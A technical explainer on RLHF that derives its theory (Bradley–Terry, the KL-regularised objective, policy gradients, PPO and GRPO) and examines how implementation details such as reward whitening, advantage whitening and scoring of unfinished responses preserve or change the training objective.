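# RLHF implementation details and the theoretical assumptions they satisfy or break

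## How RLHF works and what its theory assumes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits goals that people can recognise more easily than they can write down, such as a useful reply or a faithful summary. Researchers first tried it on control problems, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three kinds of training that now follow pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Instruction tuning teaches the model to follow requests. Preference tuning, where RLHF is the dominant method, fits the model to human preferences. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains the model on problems where an automatic checker can score the answer, usually with 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. RLHF and training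 on verifiable rewards share much of their code.

The theory of RLHF consists of a model of how people choose between two answers, an objective that trades reward against drift from a starting model, and a formula for the gradient of that objective. Working code requires many more decisions. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) rebuilds an early OpenAI experiment on summarizing Reddit posts and lists over twenty details that a programmer has to settle. Some details of this kind change the goal of training, and identifying them requires an exact statement of the theory.

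### From human comparisons to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the RLHF pipeline in three steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to a set of prompts and the model learns to predict those answers token by token (a token is a word or part of one). Next, people compare several answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns from these choices to give any prompt and response a single score. In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model toward answers that score well. The literature calls the model in training the policy. A frozen copy from the start of this step serves as the reference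 policy.

Huang and colleagues used 116,722 examples for supervised fine-tuning and 92,858 comparisons to train the reward model. The reward model began as a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra linear layer, which turns the network's internal state into a number.

Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It posits a hidden score $r^*(x,y)$ for each response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ then depends only on the gap between their scores:

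$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ preferred}) = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 0 between two responses gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73.1% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 2 gives it 88.1%. The model assumes that people's choices follow this pattern, so if 73.1% of choices favour A over B and 73.1% favour B over C, then 88.1% must favour A over C. It cannot represent preferences that run in a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

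The reward model $r_\phi$, with weights $\phi$, learns by maximum likelihood. Its loss is

$$L(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and the average runs over the comparisons in the data. A comparison costs 0.313 when the preferred response is one point ahead and 1.313 when it is one point behind.

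This loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding any amount $f(x)$ to every score for prompt $x$ leaves it unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a popular method that skips the separate reward model, proves this as a lemma and calls two reward functions that differ only in this way equivalent. Comparisons therefore fix scores only up to a constant per prompt. If a response to one prompt scores 3 and a response to another scores 1, the data don't show that the first response is better. The comparisons do constrain how large the gaps between scores for the same prompt should be, because doubling every score changes the predicted 73.1% to 88.1%.

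Practitioners usually set the reward model's zero point by hand. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, normalizes the reward model's scores to mean 0 and variance 1 over answers from the starting model. Shifting the mean subtracts the same constant from every score, so the offsets between prompts remain undetermined. Rescaling changes the gaps between scores for the same prompt, which the comparisons do constrain, and whether that matters depends on the objective.

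### The objective and its best policy

A policy that chased the score alone would run into trouble. The reward model is accurate only on answers resembling those that people compared, and a policy under pressure will find others that score well for bad reasons. RLHF therefore charges the policy for moving away from the reference policy. The objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

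Here $D$ is the collection of prompts, $\pi$ the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference policy and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty for drifting from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The order of its arguments matters. The reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, averages over the policy's responses, while the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}, \pi)$, averages over the reference policy's responses.

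The best policy has a closed form, and the derivation takes three lines. Fix a prompt and put reward and penalty under one average:

$$\frac{J(\pi)}{\beta} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The numerator is almost a probability distribution. It needs only division by its sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, which gives

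$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi^*)$$

$Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is zero when its two arguments are equal and positive otherwise, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) interprets this result as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence and $\pi^*$ as the posterior. Under this interpretation, training approximates the posterior by reducing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi^*)$, which is different from the penalty $\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$.

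For example, suppose there are two answers, each with reference probability 0.5, and their rewards are 1 and 0. At $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives the better answer with probability $e/(e+1) = 0.731$. At $\beta = 0.1$, that probability is $e^{10}/(e^{10}+1) = 0.99995$.

At $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives the worse answer more than a quarter of the time because giving it less often would increase the KL penalty by more than the expected reward. The reference policy has an expected reward of 0.5 and no penalty, so its objective value (reward minus penalty) is 0.5. A policy that always gives the better answer has an expected reward of 1 and a penalty of $\log 2 = 0.693$, so its objective value is 0.307, lower than the reference policy's. The optimal policy has an expected reward of 0.731 and a penalty of 0.111, which gives an objective value of 0.620.

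The best policy also depends on the reference policy. If the better answer has a reference probability of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the best policy at $\beta = 1$ gives it only 23% of the time. An answer with a reference probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

The closed form also shows how shifting or rescaling the reward affects the best policy. Adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt multiplies every $e^{r/\beta}$ by the same factor, which cancels when we divide by $Z(x)$, so the best policy doesn't change. This is the second lemma of Rafailov and colleagues. By their first lemma, comparisons can't determine this constant, but the best policy doesn't depend on it. Rescaling the reward generally does change the best policy. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, divide the whole objective by the penalty weight,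 which shows that only the ratio $r/\beta$ matters. Halving every reward is therefore the same as doubling $\beta$, and in the two-answer case at $\beta = 1$ it lowers the probability from 0.731 to 0.622.

Training on verifiable rewards often drops the KL penalty. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), a paper on solving mathematics problems with software tools, omits it from the objective and takes rewards from a rule-based checker. Lambert reports that many adaptations of RLHF code to reasoning turn the penalty off. Without it, the closed form no longer applies. Any policy that puts all its probability on top-scoring answers is optimal, and when the checker outputs only 0 or 1, many policies meet that condition. The objective does not distinguish among them, so the result depends on the starting model and the details of the optimizer.

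### The policy gradient and its baseline

Writing $\pi^*$ down is easy, but $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response and is far too expensive to compute. RLHF instead approaches the optimum by gradient ascent, a long series of changes to the network's weights $\theta$, each in a direction that raises the objective. For one prompt, with $R(y)$ for the reward of a response after the penalty, the gradient is

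$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, R(y) = \sum_y R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

The middle step uses the identity $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$. This makes the last expression an average over the policy's own responses, which code can estimate by sampling responses, multiplying each one's score by the gradient of its log-probability, and averaging the results. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so $\log \pi_\theta(y)$ and its gradient are both sums over tokens.

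One subtlety hides in $R$. The penalty inside it contains $\log \pi_\theta$ and so depends on $\theta$ itself, yet the first equality treats $R$ as fixed. The missing term is $-\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)]$, and it is zero, for a reason that has a much wider use. Take any number $b$ that does not depend on the sampled response. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

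An implementation can therefore subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward $R(y)$ without changing the average gradient. When $b$ is the expected reward for the prompt, the difference $R(y) - b$ is the advantage, which measures how much better the response did than expected.

Baselines reduce noise in the gradient estimate. The two-answer example shows this if we drop the penalty and let a single weight $\theta$ set the probability of the better answer to $\sigma(\theta)$. At $\theta = 0$ that probability is 0.5, and $\nabla \log \pi$ is 0.5 for the better answer and −0.5 for the worse. Without a baseline, a single sample gives a gradient of 0.5 or 0 with equal chance, for an average of 0.25. With $b = 0.5$, every sample gives exactly 0.25, so one is enough. With $b = 10$, a sample gives −4.5 or +5. The average is still 0.25, but estimating it accurately would take a large batch.

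### PPO and GRPO

Generating long responses is slow, so engineers like to take several updates from each batch of samples. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, point out that repeated steps on the same samples with the plain gradient lack a justification and often change the policy destructively. After one update the samples no longer come from the current policy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) corrects for that with the probability ratio, a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it, $\pi_{\text{old}}$:

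$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

$$J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\min(\rho_t A_t,\; \bar\rho_t A_t)\big]$$

In these formulas, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it, and $A_t$ is the token's advantage. The average $\mathbb{E}_t$ is over the tokens in the batch. The clipped ratio $\bar\rho_t$ is $\rho_t$ with any value outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ replaced by the nearer limit, where $\varepsilon$ is typically 0.2. PPO computes the advantage using a value network, another model that predicts at each token how much reward is still to come.

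Suppose a token has a positive advantage and the old policy gave it probability 0.10. Once updates raise the probability above 0.12, the ratio exceeds 1.2, the objective is flat, and the token stops contributing to the gradient. For a token with a negative advantage, the flat region begins when the ratio drops below 0.8. The minimum in the formula preserves the gradient when an update has moved a token's probability the wrong way, so later updates can correct it. Before any update on the batch, the ratio is 1 and the PPO gradient equals the plain policy gradient. Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, scoring a random policy 0 and the best result 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the same objective with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39. Those experiments trained small networks to walk from scratch, a very different setting from fine-tuning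 a language model that already writes well.

PPO requires a reward at every token, but a reward model scores whole responses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, which puts the score on the last token and spreads the KL penalty over all of them. The penalty at each token is $\beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$, evaluated at that token. These penalties sum to $\beta$ times the log-ratio for the whole response, and the average of that log-ratio over the policy's samples is the reverse KL in the objective.

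*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which dispenses with the value network, typically a model about as large as the policy. For each prompt it samples a group of $G$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_G$ with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ and compares each response with its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

$$S_i = \sum_{t \le |y_i|} \Big(\min(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\; \bar\rho_{i,t} A_i) - \beta\, \hat{k}_{i,t}\Big), \qquad J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{S_1/|y_1| + \dots + S_G/|y_G|}{G}\right]$$

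The outer average runs over prompts and over groups sampled from $\pi_{\text{old}}$. Response $i$ has $|y_i|$ tokens, which all share the advantage $A_i$. Its ratio at token $t$ is $\rho_{i,t}$ before clipping and $\bar\rho_{i,t}$ after. The term $\hat{k}_{i,t}$ estimates the reverse KL at that token. GRPO puts this term in the loss, whereas PPO-based RLHF subtracts its penalty from the reward. If one of four responses is right, the rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 have mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.433, so the right response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58.

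DeepSeek's own run used groups of 64, a $\beta$ of 0.04, one update per batch and a learned reward model for mathematics. It raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH set. These gains are good evidence for the recipe as a whole but almost none for its separate parts, several of which have no counterpart in the policy gradient. Lambert notes that one such part, the division by response length, comes from common practice and does not appear in any formal derivation of the loss.

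The group mean is almost an ordinary baseline, but it includes the response's own reward, so it is not independent of the sample. The effect is small. Lambert shows that $r_i$ minus the group mean equals $(G-1)/G$ times the difference between $r_i$ and the mean of the other responses' rewards. The mean of the others is a proper baseline, so before the division by the standard deviation, the average gradient keeps its direction and shrinks by a fixed factor, which is 0.75 for a group of four and 0.984 for a group of 64.

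### What the derivations take for granted

These results hold only under conditions that papers seldom list in one place. Seven of them bear on the code.

1. Every response has a defined score. The objective averages over everything the policy can write, including answers that hit the length limit in mid-sentence. A reward model does not cover those. Huang and colleagues read the score only at the EOS token, the token with which a model ends its response, and they found the network's output at other positions to be almost always negative. For an unfinished answer the programmer has to supply a number from elsewhere.

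2. A constant added to the reward does not matter. This is true of the comparison loss, of the best policy and of the average gradient, provided that every response to the prompt receives the same constant. A bonus or penalty that reaches only some of them is a new reward.

3. Rewards are bounded, or at least light-tailed, which means that very high scores are extremely rare among the reference policy's answers. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) calls boundedness a standard assumption in its field. The exponential in $\pi^*$ is the reason to care. At $\beta = 0.1$, suppose that a response has a reference probability of one in a million and that all other responses score alike. It needs a lead of only 1.38 points to claim half of the best policy's output. If that lead is an error of the reward model, the theoretically optimal policy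 makes the error half the time.

4. The objective does not depend on the batch. In the theory $r(x,y)$ is a fixed function of prompt and response. Once code rescales rewards by statistics of the current batch, the same answer to the same prompt counts for more or less according to the company it happens to keep.

5. The gradient is unbiased, so that its average over samples equals the true gradient of the stated objective. Noise in an unbiased gradient washes out over many batches. A bias pushes the same way in every batch and adds up.

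6. Samples come from the policy whose probabilities enter the formula. According to Lambert, the derivations need this to hold exactly and practice never quite manages it, partly because the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can compute slightly different probabilities from identical weights. Smaller things break it too. Dropout, a technique that disables random parts of a network during training, makes the same token's probability vary from one pass to the next, and Huang and colleagues turn it off so that PPO's ratios start at 1.

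7. Steps are small. A gradient describes the objective only near the current weights, and the clipped PPO objective matches the unclipped one only to first order around a ratio of 1. Practice varies widely here. Lambert cites one system, DAPO, that takes 16 updates per batch, and another, Tülu 3, that takes four for its models with 8 and 70 billion parameters but only one at 405 billion, for the sake of stability. With a single update per batch the clip never acts.

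Even when all seven assumptions hold, training may not reach the closed-form policy. The derivation allows the policy to be any distribution, but a network can represent only some distributions, and gradient ascent finds only some of those. Theorists have begun to study this gap in simplified settings. Li and colleagues assume that the true reward is a linear function of bounded features, that the training code has access to that reward, and that the prompts cover the feature space increasingly well as their number $n$ grows. Under these conditions, the shortfall of plain gradient ascent after $T$ steps is at most of order $T^{-1/4} + n^{-1/2}$, up to logarithmic factors. The result applies to ascent on the stated objective and does not automatically extend to an objective with clipping, whitening (rescaling a batch of numbers to unit standard deviation) or length averaging added.

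### Details that preserve the objective and details that change it

An implementation detail is objective-preserving if it leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and objective-changing otherwise. A useful test is whether the detail would still change the final policy with unlimited batch size and training time.

Whether a change to the reward preserves the optimal policy can depend on the rest of the setup. Subtracting the same constant from every reward always preserves it. Halving every reward changes the optimal policy in RLHF with a fixed $\beta$, as the drop from 0.731 to 0.622 showed, but preserves it if $\beta$ is halved too. Halving also preserves it in training without a KL penalty, since the same answers still score highest. A result about rescaling from verifiable-reward training may therefore not carry over to RLHF, and vice versa.

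A preserving detail can still do harm, because it can change the variance of the gradient, the stability of a run and the policy that a finite run reaches. In the two-answer example without a penalty, suppose the policy starts at even odds and takes one update from one sample, with a learning rate of 1. With a baseline of 0.5, the probability of the better answer rises from 0.5 to 0.562, whichever answer is sampled. With a baseline of 10, it rises to 0.993 if the worse answer is sampled and falls to 0.011 if the better one is. Both baselines have the same best policy and average gradient, but after one step half of the runs with the larger baseline give the worse answer 99 times in 100.

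## Centring and whitening rewards, and scoring unfinished answers

The RLHF implementation that OpenAI used in 2019 and 2020, and that Huang and colleagues later rebuilt, makes several adjustments between the reward model's output and the gradient. It shifts the scores to a chosen zero point, replaces the score of an unfinished response with −1, rescales the rewards of all tokens in a batch and finally rescales the advantages. In theory, adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt changes neither the best policy nor the average gradient. But PPO assigns rewards to tokens, and responses differ in length, so this guarantee doesn't cover a constant added to every token's reward.

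### The zero point and the scale of the scores

Training on comparisons does not fix the average level of a reward model's scores, so the level can vary widely between training runs. Huang and colleagues trained 2.8-billion-parameter reward models with four random seeds, and the average validation score was 0.925, with a standard deviation of 2.386 between seeds. The spread of scores within a model, which the comparisons do constrain, varied much less, averaging 1.361 with a standard deviation of 0.206 between seeds.

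OpenAI's 2019 code adjusts both the mean and the scale of the reward model's scores, as Huang and colleagues describe in an earlier rebuild of that code. It applies a gain of $1/\sigma$ and a bias of $-\mu/\sigma$ to every score, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of the pretrained model's responses. It computes both constants before training the reward model and again afterwards. The 2020 summarization recipe adjusts only the mean, using a bias that makes the human-written reference summaries score 0 on average.

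The bias preserves the objective as long as every response receives it. The gain changes the objective, because the KL penalty enters later and escapes the rescaling:

$$\frac{r - \mu}{\sigma} - \beta \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(r - \mu - \beta\sigma \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)$$

The penalty now has weight $\beta\sigma$ in the units of the original reward. In the earlier case of two equally likely answers with rewards 1 and 0, $\sigma$ is 0.5, so normalization has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Huang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05 and did not rescale. If they had divided the scores by their standard deviation on the validation set, the same setting would have acted like a $\beta$ of 0.068 for the 2.8-billion-parameter reward model and 0.096 for the 6.9-billion-parameter one, whose standard deviation was 1.912.

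If the scale of the scores is an accident of training, dividing it out lets one value of $\beta$ work for many reward models. But under the Bradley–Terry model, the scale carries information. Wide gaps between scores mean that people mostly agree on which answer is better, and normalization erases the difference between a task on which they agree and one on which they are split.

*Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this kind of normalization, whose constants stay fixed throughout PPO, from whitening, which computes a new factor for every batch. With fixed constants, the reward is still a function of the prompt and the response. If the code instead divided scores by the spread in each batch and then added the KL penalty, the effective $\beta$ would drift during training even though no setting had changed. If the spread fell from 2 to 0.5, for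 example, the effective $\beta$ would fall to a quarter of its earlier value.

### Whitening the rewards of single tokens

OpenAI's code avoids that drift by whitening after it has spread the KL penalty over the tokens and put the score on the last one. The whitening function takes the mean $m$ and the standard deviation $s$ over all these token rewards, subtracts $m$, divides by $s$ and then adds $m$ back:

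$$\text{whiten}(r_t) = \frac{r_t - m}{s} + m = \frac{r_t}{s} + m\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

The name of the switch for the last step is easy to misread. The code adds the mean back when `shift_mean` is False, but the accompanying text in both rebuilds describes the reverse. Huang and colleagues run the function on nine rewards spaced evenly from 1.2 to 2.0, with a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.258. With the mean added back, the results run from 0.05 to 3.15 and still average 1.6.

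Keeping the mean seems to leave the level of the reward alone, and for the average token it does. But PPO works with returns, and a return is the sum of the rewards from a given token to the end. Every token has received the constant $m(1 - 1/s)$, so a response with more tokens collects it more often. If $R(y)$ is the sum of a response's rewards before whitening and $|y|$ its number of tokens, the sum afterwards is

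$$\sum_t \text{whiten}(r_t) = \frac{1}{s}\Big(R(y) - m(1-s)\,|y|\Big)$$

The factor $1/s$ multiplies both the score and the KL penalty, so it doesn't change the balance between them or $\beta$. The other term adds a penalty of $m(1-s)$ per token, which is not in the stated objective.

Suppose a batch contains two responses, one of 5 tokens and one of 15, each with a score of 2 on its last token and no KL penalty. The 20 token rewards add up to 4, so their mean is $m = 0.2$. Their squares average 0.4, so their standard deviation is $s = \sqrt{0.4 - 0.04} = 0.6$. Whitening divides each reward by $s$, which turns each score of 2 into 3.33, and then adds $0.2 \times (1 - 1/0.6) = -0.133$ to every token. The short response ends up with a return of $3.33 - 5 \times 0.133 = 2.67$, twice the long one's $3.33 - 15 \times 0.133 = 1.33$, although both received the same score.

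The direction of the effect depends on the batch. The longer response comes out ahead if both responses score −2, because the mean changes sign, and also if both score 6, because the standard deviation exceeds 1.

| Score of both responses | $m$ | $s$ | Constant per token | Return with 5 tokens | Return with 15 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.133 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| −2 | −0.2 | 0.6 | +0.133 | −2.67 | −1.33 |
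| 6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | +0.267 | 4.67 | 7.33 |
| −6 | −0.6 | 1.8 | −0.267 | −4.67 | −7.33 |

For summaries of about 30 tokens, $s$ stays below 1 until scores reach roughly 5.6. If every summary in a batch has 30 tokens and scores 3, then $m$ is 0.1, $s$ is 0.54 and each token carries a penalty equal to 0.046 points of the original reward. Ten extra tokens add a penalty of 0.46 points, roughly a quarter to a third of the standard deviation of the validation scores above. That is small enough to go unnoticed in a single response, but it consistently favours shorter summaries as long as $m$ stays positive and $s$ stays below 1.

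The value network cannot remove this penalty. It can learn to predict the constants still to come, but at each token the policy can end the response and avoid the penalty on every later token. The constant therefore still affects the comparison between stopping and continuing.

Everything above assumes that the padding after a short response is left out of the sum. OpenAI's 2019 code samples a fixed number of tokens, 24 in its style experiments, and continues past any EOS token. If all 24 positions keep their rewards, every response gets the same total and the effect vanishes. The 2020 recipe, as Huang and colleagues reconstruct it, also samples a fixed number of tokens but then overwrites everything after the first EOS token with padding. The whitening function they print takes no mask, so it averages over every position it receives and writes the constant to all of them, including padding.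 The totals match again if the returns include the padding, but they differ if the code blanks the padding after whitening. With both example responses padded to 15 tokens, the returns are then 3.34 and 2.00, and the gap between them is almost exactly the same as before.

Later libraries have a masked version of whitening. An older PPO trainer from Hugging Face, the company behind the training library TRL, imports a whitening function that accepts a mask. When a mask excludes padding from both the statistics and the returns, the penalty per token applies in full.

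Huang and colleagues compared PPO with and without reward whitening on their summarization task. With whitening, the summaries were shorter, and GPT-3.5, acting as the judge, preferred them to the human-written references less often. Among summaries of similar length, the two versions did about equally well. GPT-3.5 was also generally more likely to prefer a PPO summary if it was longer, so the lower win rate with whitening may reflect the summaries' length more than their quality.

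The per-token penalty may explain the shorter summaries, though the paper did not test this. The scores fit this explanation for the later part of training. In two printed examples, the PPO model's summaries score 2.87 and 1.33, and with positive scores of that size, whitening penalises extra tokens. Summaries of the same posts from the fine-tuned model that PPO starts from score −3.42 and −3.99, so whitening may have favoured extra tokens early in training. Another possible explanation is a mismatch of scale, because the value network begins as a copy of the reward model and therefore predicts on the raw scale, while whitening puts the returns on a different one. Dividing the rewards by $s$ without subtracting the mean could separate the two explanations, since it rescales the returns but adds no constant.

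The changing scale also makes the value network harder to use after training. Liu and colleagues used it to guide a search for better text, which requires adding its predictions to raw rewards. After whitening, those predictions contain a batch-specific factor that is unknown during the search. For their sentiment and toxicity experiments, they retrained the models without whitening. For a chatbot trained with whitening and an automatically adjusted $\beta$, they had to leave the KL term out of the search.

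TRL now leaves reward whitening off by default, according to Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* page. The page's test used this default to train a one-billion-parameter model on the same summarization task. A GPT-4o mini judge preferred the PPO model's summaries 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the fine-tuned model it started from. PPO can evidently work on this task without reward whitening.

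### Whitening the advantages of a whole batch

The code applies the whitening function a second time after computing the advantages. This time it leaves the mean at zero, subtracting the average advantage from every token's advantage and dividing by the standard deviation. Subtracting a constant from every token does no harm at this stage.

A constant added to the rewards accumulates with length because each token's reward counts toward the return of every earlier token. An advantage, by contrast, multiplies only the gradient of its own token's log-probability. Given the tokens before it, that gradient averages to zero, by the previous section's baseline argument applied at each position. A constant added to the advantages therefore adds zero to the gradient on average, even though a longer response includes it more times. This holds if the loss gives every token equal weight and the constant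 doesn't depend on the sampled token. A batch average does depend on the sampled token slightly, but the effect is negligible with thousands of tokens in the batch.

Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the whole batch's gradient by one number, so it acts like a change of step size and keeps the relative weights of responses within the batch the same. However, it changes how much each batch counts relative to others. When nearly all advantages in a batch are equal, it amplifies the remaining noise to the usual size. GRPO divides by a separate standard deviation for each prompt, which changes the relative weights of prompts within a batch and raises other problems.

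Where whitening happens in the code also matters. In verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning on language models, the function that computes advantages adds the value predictions to the unwhitened advantages to get the returns, then whitens the advantages over response tokens only. The value network therefore learns from returns on the same scale as the rewards passed to the function. Reward whitening happens earlier, so it also changes the value network's targets.

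There is little evidence on how much advantage whitening contributes to RLHF. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, report that TRL's version of PPO uses it and describes it as important. Their own algorithm, which trains the policy by regression on estimated returns, has no equivalent step. With one-billion-parameter policies, it reached about the same RLHF reward as PPO on Reddit summaries and single-turn dialogue. A GPT-4o mini judge preferred its answers, though on only 32 prompts per dataset. The two algorithms differ in too many ways for this to count as an ablation, but the result does show that a method without whitened advantages can match PPO at this scale.

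### Giving a score to a response that does not end

The comparisons train the reward model's output only at the EOS token, which the code of Huang and colleagues locates as the token just before the first padding token. In one printed example, a summary ends with "leave me alone?" and then the EOS token. The output is −3.93 at "me", −1.83 at "alone", 0.24 at the question mark and 0.65 at the EOS token. If the length limit had fallen two tokens earlier, the last available output would have been −1.83, a drop unrelated to the quality of the summary.

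OpenAI's early code gave unfinished responses a fixed reward. In the 2019 experiments, a continuation had to contain a full stop between its 16th and 24th tokens, as a rough sign that a sentence had ended. The code cut the text at that full stop and gave any continuation without one a reward of −1. Huang and colleagues infer that the 2020 summarization work did the same with the EOS token. The model samples 48 tokens (53 with the rebuild's tokenizer), the code cuts the text at the first EOS token, and a response without one gets −1 in place of its score. They call this the EOS trick. It gives every response a defined reward and discourages responses that run to the limit.

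The score of −1 for unfinished responses depends on the centring step, because only some responses receive it and so it does not cancel the way a shift of all scores does. With reference summaries at an average of 0, an unfinished response ranks one point below a typical human summary. Without centring, the reference summaries might have averaged −3. An unfinished response would then have ranked two points above them, and training would have rewarded the policy for rambling until it hit the limit. The differences between seeds reported above are large enough for this to happen by chance. At a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.05$, a lead of even one point multiplies a response's relative probability under the optimal policy by $e^{20}$, or nearly half a billion.

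Centring removes this danger only on average. Training on comparisons leaves the reward's offset undetermined for each prompt, and a single bias cannot correct every offset. For one Reddit post, about unwanted feelings for a friend, the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model scores the human-written summary at −1.66 and the fine-tuned model's summary at −3.42. Both summaries are finished, yet they score lower than an unfinished one would. On such a prompt, the reward at the start of training favours not ending. The trained models still learned to end their summaries. One likely reason is that they had seen thousands of short, finished examples and already seldom ran on. Another is that they could learn to write finished summaries that scored much higher, since the PPO model's summary of the same post scores 2.87.

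TRL's option for missing EOS tokens subtracts a fixed amount from the score instead of replacing it, as Hugging Face explains, and the pseudocode of Brown and colleagues subtracts a penalty from every response that reaches the maximum length. With subtraction, adding a constant to all scores shifts finished and unfinished responses equally, so centring no longer matters. But the reward then depends on the untrained outputs. With a penalty of 1, the summary in the example would get −2.83 if it stopped after "alone" and −0.76 if it stopped one token later, after the question mark. Replacement would give −1 in both cases. Since the untrained outputs are mostly negative, subtraction will usually give a lower reward than replacement.

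Strictly speaking, both methods change the objective, because they assign rewards to some responses that had none under the original objective.

### Why the padding token must not be the EOS token

All of this assumes that the model has learned to end its responses, but a common shortcut prevents it from learning to do so. Training batches need sequences of equal length, so the code pads short ones. Many tokenizers lack a padding token, so programmers often reuse the EOS token as padding.

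During supervised fine-tuning, the code identifies padding by its token ID and leaves it out of the loss. If the EOS token has the same ID, the code also leaves out the real EOS token at the end of each example, so the model is never trained to predict when a summary is over. Huang and colleagues report that a model trained this way often keeps generating text without stopping. They use a separate padding token, and their final models' outputs always end with EOS.

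PPO cannot easily repair the omission, because the EOS trick can train a model to end its responses only if some of them already do. If no sampled response contains an EOS token, every response gets a reward of −1, so the expected reward is also −1 and every advantage is zero before the KL penalty.

### Truncated reasoning in training on verifiable rewards

Summaries of 53 tokens seldom hit the length limit. Many responses hit it when models learn to reason at length about mathematics, with an automatic checker in place of the reward model, so how to handle unfinished responses matters more. *DAPO* (2025), a report from ByteDance and Tsinghua University on training a 32-billion-parameter model, made two methods for handling such responses well known. Its checker gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise.

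By default, that system penalised truncated responses. According to the report, this adds noise because sound reasoning can lose points just for being long. The first remedy, overlong filtering, excludes truncated responses from the loss. The second, a soft overlong punishment, adds a length-based term to the reward. This term is zero up to 16,384 tokens, then decreases linearly to −1 at the 20,480-token limit. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway between these lengths, therefore earns 0.5 instead of 1.

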